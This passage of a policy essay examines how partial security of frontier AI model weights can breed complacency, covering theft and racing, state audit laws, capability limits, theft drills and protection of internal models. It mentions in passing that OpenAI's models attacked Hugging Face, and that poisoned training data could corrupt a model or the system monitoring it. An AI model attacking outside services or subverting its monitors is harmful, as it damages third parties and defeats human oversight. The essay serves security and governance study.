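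This affects how much we can conclude from the lack of any speech linking secure weights to a faster race. Officials who reasoned that way would have had little reason to hide it, because "our labs are safe, so we can press ahead" is a popular sort of message. The lack of such speeches is therefore some evidence that the reasoning isn't common. But people also act on assumptions they never state, and an official who has never considered whether a rival might steal the weights behaves much as a confident one would.

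### When officials think the labs leak

People who believe lab security is weak can also support racing. The best-known example is "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that AI labs could not protect their weights and research secrets from China. He supported secrecy and wanted the United States to build a healthy lead, partly to leave time for safety. He also expected the government to take charge of the final stages, and supported this. The labs have improved their security since then, but the legal research group LawAI still cited him in 2025 when it welcomed the Action Plan's attention to lab security.

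Theft gives a leader a reason to hurry that isn't part of the argument about the prize. Suppose China always steals each American model after six months. The United States then leads by however much progress it makes in six months, and the surest way to increase its lead is to go faster. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A thief six months behind would have been missing about one release at the 2023 pace and would be missing three or four at the 2026 pace.

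Congress's most recent response to copying is a November joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It recommends building an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, sharing information about threats, and punishing illicit extraction. The report also finds that the United States lacks a competitive model with published weights. If companies fill that gap by publishing the weights of new American models, nobody will need to steal those weights.

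Fear of theft has also pushed officials towards secrecy and control, though usually alongside other fears. The senators' questions about Chinese employees and the memorandum's offer to vet staff both reflect concern that people inside the labs could be a source of leaks. For 18 days in June, Anthropic needed a licence to let its foreign staff use its own models. The strongest proposal for government control in 2026, the bipartisan Frontier Act, arose from a different fear. The bill, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a preview of that risk.

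Poor lab security is also a reason for restraint, since a country that can't protect a dangerous model may be building it for its enemies. The critic who warned Anthropic's staff about Chinese theft made roughly this point, but the White House's plan, order and memorandum omit it. Confidence in the labs could make officials less careful only if they took the danger of theft more seriously than they seem to now.

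## What could prevent complacency about partial security?

A lab is less likely to overrate its security if it has to state which attackers it expects to stop, for how long, and how confidently. Precise claims won't stop the lab from building a riskier model or neglecting to prepare for a theft, so those problems need other remedies. All these remedies have drawbacks, and some can make people complacent in a new way.

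### Stating what the security is for

Suppose a lab announces that its weights have "industry-leading protection aligned with SL3". A more useful version might read:

> If a criminal group of ten professionals worked throughout 2027 and spent $1 million trying to copy our newest model's weights, we think it would have at most a 10% chance of success. This estimate allows for help from one employee, either ours or a cloud provider's. It does not cover attempts to sabotage the model or attacks by leading intelligence services, which we do not expect to be able to stop.

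This claim is about what would happen in an attack, so a year without one can't make poor security look good. It also doesn't depend on who counts as an insider, which Anthropic and its critics were still disputing six months after the company announced its ASL-3 protections.

Sabotage needs a separate mention because defences against theft may do little to prevent it. A cap on outgoing data keeps the weights in, but it doesn't check the huge amounts of training data that labs have to bring in. An attacker could hide something in that data to corrupt the model or the system that monitors it.

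The 10% estimate would be mostly judgement. To support it with tests alone, at the usual 95% confidence level, the lab would need 29 such groups to try and all fail, which could cost $29 million. Even one or two tests are worthwhile, though, because a single success would cast serious doubt on the estimate. The testers should be independent, choose their own methods and report to a regulator as well as to the lab, so that managers can't hide a bad result.

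One drawback is that the regulator would then hold a file listing weaknesses that any thief would want. Another is that a board may treat "10%" as a measurement and become more confident than it was when the claim was vague.

### What audits achieved elsewhere

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in seven American security regimes (one of their tables lists eight). The regimes covered chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, health records, card payments and government contractors.

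Letting organisations assess their own security has worked badly in health care and defence. In the early years of HIPAA, the US law that protects health records, officials relied mainly on self-assessment. When they began to audit a sample of organisations, they found widespread noncompliance, and many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let its contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that some did not use multifactor login, a measure RAND expects of an AI lab even at SL1, its lowest security level. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win contracts.

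Frontier labs have far more money and expertise than a typical clinic or small contractor, so their self-assessments may be more accurate. But they too decide for themselves whether their security is adequate.

The regimes encouraged compliance by rewarding good security or penalising bad security. A cloud company can lose its authorisation to serve federal agencies, and a nuclear operator can lose its licence. The health department lists breaches affecting more than 500 people on a web page known as the "wall of shame". Regulators used their harshest penalties sparingly and usually gave organisations a chance to fix the problem first.

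Public shaming would work less well for stolen weights, because a lab can avoid it by not noticing the theft. A regulator could reduce this problem by penalising poor monitoring more heavily than a theft that the lab discovered and reported promptly.

Audits also need staff. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30% while breaches and complaints rose substantially. There are only a few frontier labs to inspect, but each inspection would take much more skill than a HIPAA investigation.

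Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regimes produced the best security, because little security data is public. Their evidence that audits reveal rule violations is therefore stronger than their evidence that audits keep attackers out. For AI, their strictest option would have the government run its own penetration tests (attempts to break in) and require quarterly risk reports from developers. They expect this option to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden on industry.

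### The new audit laws

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. Each year, an outside auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any deviations and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

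A pre-final version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. It also requires developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of the risks from their internal use of models.

California passed two audit laws in September 2026, but neither requires labs to hire an auditor. Under the first, SB 813, the state will designate expert "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. The second, AB 1405, regulates the auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

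| | Illinois | California, SB 813 | California, AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| What the state does | Receives the redacted report and can sue for penalties | Sets criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors | Opens a register by January 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from covered audits |
| How the law protects independence | No financial interest between auditor and developer, and no pay that depends on the result | No pay that depends on the result, and no control by the developer | No job-seeking with the client during an audit, and no compromising interests |

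SB 813 gives labs some reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues a developer over harm done by its AI, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The state must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, which may prevent some false confidence.

### Can a certificate make people complacent?

The Illinois audit could easily give a false impression of security. The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law, which mostly requires the developer to write a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, but doesn't have to commit the developer to any particular level of protection. A lab that aimed only for SL2, and achieved it, could get a clean report.

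The law has a similar gap in its requirements for incident response. A framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents", but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer could therefore comply without any plan for a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

Businesses that handle payment card data use outside scanning tools to show they meet the industry's security standard. When researchers tested the scanners, some did not consistently detect known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that completing the steps has made them secure. More flexible rules encourage broader thinking about security, but they give companies more room to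 underinvest and require auditors to rely more on judgement.

Independent checks are also difficult to fund. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR ran the investigation on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. An investigator OpenAI disliked might not have been able to afford the work, though none of this shows that METR went easy on the company.

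Illinois can already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering its law. A similar fee could pay for the audits, with the state choosing the auditors so that developers couldn't replace a strict one with a lenient one. Certificates could also include an expiry date and list the attackers they don't cover, though boards would still have to read beyond the first page.

### Limits that hold when security improves

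Even a lab with accurate beliefs might respond to better security by taking too much risk, as in Trammell's model. A fixed limit on capability prevents this. In the earlier example, doubling protection from 2 to 4 raises the chance of disaster from 39% to 53% once the lab responds by raising capability. If a rule lets the lab raise capability from 1 to no more than 2, the chance stays at 39%.

Any limit below 2 therefore makes disaster less likely than it was before the upgrade. The limit can let capability grow, but only more slowly than protection. Whoever sets the limit must still judge how much protection has improved, and will set it too high if they overestimate the improvement.

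Trammell also prefers measures that people underrate, because a lab responds to the protection it thinks it has. Suppose protection really does rise from 2 to 4:

| What the lab thinks its protection is | Capability it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2, because it notices no change | 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 2 | 39% |
| 4, which is correct | 3 | 53% |
| 6 | 5 | 71% |

The extreme version of this idea is to improve safety secretly. Trammell doubts this is usually possible, since a lab has to know about a safety measure to use it. A security team could perhaps add monitoring without telling the board, but if the board found out, it would have little reason to trust the team's next report. It would be better for the team to give an honest range and for the board to plan on the low end. If the team says protection is between 3 and 5, and the board acts as if it were 3, the upgrade at least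 doesn't make disaster more likely.

A limit could apply to what a lab trains or to what it deploys. Limits on deployment protect less against theft, because a thief can steal a model that the lab never releases, though they may reduce the number of data centres that hold a copy. Limits on training are more effective, but the lab gives up more, because it loses whatever good the model would have done and may fall behind rivals that the limit doesn't cover. A lab can also relax a limit it set for itself, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

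Another approach is to require that **the case for building a model hold even if someone steals it**. The developer would have to assume, for example, that a thief gets the weights six months after training and removes the safeguards. It might argue that by then software companies will have fixed the flaws the model can find. There may be no good argument for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, in which case the developer would have to leave out the dangerous knowledge or not build the model.

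Under this rule, a developer can't use confidence in its security to justify a riskier model, because its case isn't allowed to rely on security at all. But the developer then has less reason to pay for better protection, since protection no longer helps it get approval. The rule therefore has to supplement a security standard rather than replace it. Developers could also get around the rule by assuming that theft would happen later than is realistic, or by arguing that rivals' models are just as dangerous, so one more stolen model would make little difference.

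### Practising for a theft

Labs could stage a theft to test how well they would respond to a real one. A red team would try to copy a dummy file, as large as the real weights, from a protected server without warning the staff who monitor the server. The lab would record how long it took for an alarm to go off, for someone to answer it and for them to cut the connection.

The managers would then assume that the thief had stolen the file, and work through the decisions for which no frontier lab appears to have published a plan, such as whom to warn first. This is probably the more useful half of the drill. But drills interrupt other work, and staff who have been through several may dismiss a real alarm as another exercise. If staff learn of a drill beforehand, as they did before some of the airport tests, the results will make security look better than it is.

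A lab could also **reserve part of its security budget for detection and response**. Otherwise managers may cut that spending after a quiet year because the people watching for intruders seem to have had little to do. But spending is a poor measure of vigilance, since a system whose alerts nobody reads can cost as much as one that works. The lab could instead set a target for the drills, such as cutting the connection within ten minutes, and increase the budget whenever it missed the target.

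### Guarding the models that never leave the lab

A lab's most dangerous model may be one that the public can't use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", under which a company would by default give stronger protection to any internal model riskier than its best public model. That protection would have to stop standard operations by leading state services, which is roughly SL4.

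The essay asks companies to list all their internal models, including:

- versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing;
- models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, so that they can study the behaviour;
- models built only for internal work, such as AI research;
- more permissive versions for specialists, such as people who defend computer networks.

An automated process would then pick out the models that need a full risk assessment, based partly on what a thief could do with them and what access the models have to the company's systems. This matters because a company may never test a variant that it doesn't plan to release. OpenAI's framework requires extra protection during development only for models that have reached its Critical threshold or that OpenAI expects to reach it, so an untested variant could go without that protection.

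The extra protection would help most with models more capable than any the company sells. It would help less with an unsafeguarded version of a public model, because a thief who stole the public model's weights could remove the safeguards himself. The company would have to protect both versions equally well, or the thief would take the less protected one.

Protecting a few models first would let a company try out stronger security before applying it everywhere. The essay recommends that companies publish milestones and ask staff how the controls would affect their work. But managers may feel more comfortable building dangerous models once the company has a secure place to keep them.

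### What strict security costs research

Strict security would probably slow safety research as well as the development of more powerful models. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage supports strong protection for weights but accepts this drawback. If fewer employees can access the weights, fewer can contribute to some projects, and if a lab limits what each employee knows, fewer people look at each problem. He thinks a company couldn't accept a measure that slowed its work by 50% or drove its researchers to a competitor.

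Safety research may suffer more than other work, because much of it consists of trying things on the newest model and seeing how it reacts. Researchers might have to wait for approval before each experiment, or for someone to unlock a workspace after a false alarm. Those who study a model's internal workings might be unable to export their data, since it could reveal too much about the weights. Researchers might also lose the newest models' help with their work, which will be a bigger loss as those models improve.

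How strict security affects safety depends on how much it slows safety research compared with capability work. If it slows both by 20%, each new model arrives later but with as much safety research behind it as before. If it slows capability work by 20% and safety research by 30%, the lab takes 25% longer to build the model but does 12.5% less safety research before finishing it, so the public gets a later model that the lab understands less well. Nobody seems to have measured these slowdowns at a frontier lab, so it isn't clear which case is more realistic.

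A lab could reduce the problem by giving safety researchers priority for approvals and secure workspaces, or by letting them do early work on less sensitive models. But every exception gives a thief another possible way in, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable model.

### The case against giving up

Frank talk about the limits of security could lead people to conclude that protecting weights is pointless. Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who think labs can't protect AI systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He finds this view reasonable but disagrees with it. Fatalism can have the same effect as complacency, since a manager who thinks the weights are safe and one who thinks their theft is inevitable may both refuse to pay for better monitoring.

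He mainly argues that labs don't have to protect everything. Researchers can remember an algorithmic idea and explain it in a sentence or two, so he expects most such secrets to be impractical to guard. Weights are easier to protect because a model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and hardly anyone needs direct access to the file. Even researchers can usually work by sending the model questions and reading its answers. A lab can therefore restrict what leaves the data centre without making the model useless.

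He also points out that security sometimes works. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, although the weapons have to be ready for use. Companies routinely protect the private keys that secure internet traffic, even though billions of people rely on them every day.

These comparisons are encouraging but imperfect. A cryptographic key is a tiny file that its owner can lock in a vault and use through a narrow interface, while the weights of a popular model have to run on many machines in many places. Keys also get stolen, as happened to Microsoft in 2023. The comparison fits best for a model that a lab runs in one building for a few users, and differential security would protect that kind of model first.

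Finally, Brundage argues that governments and philanthropists should pay for shared tools, such as chips that keep weights encrypted during use and well-documented software that lets staff work with a model without being able to copy it. Labs would adopt stronger security sooner if it slowed them down less. He accepts that the security that companies can afford on their own won't stop the most capable states from stealing very powerful systems.

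His idea of success is partial too. Labs would be very confident that the weights of their most important models could not leave without several people's approval, and well-funded penetration tests would check this repeatedly. Labs could balance security against convenience differently for each model. The tests would help against both fatalism and complacency, because repeated failures by a strong team would give pessimists a reason to reconsider, and a successful attack would give the board a reason to do so.
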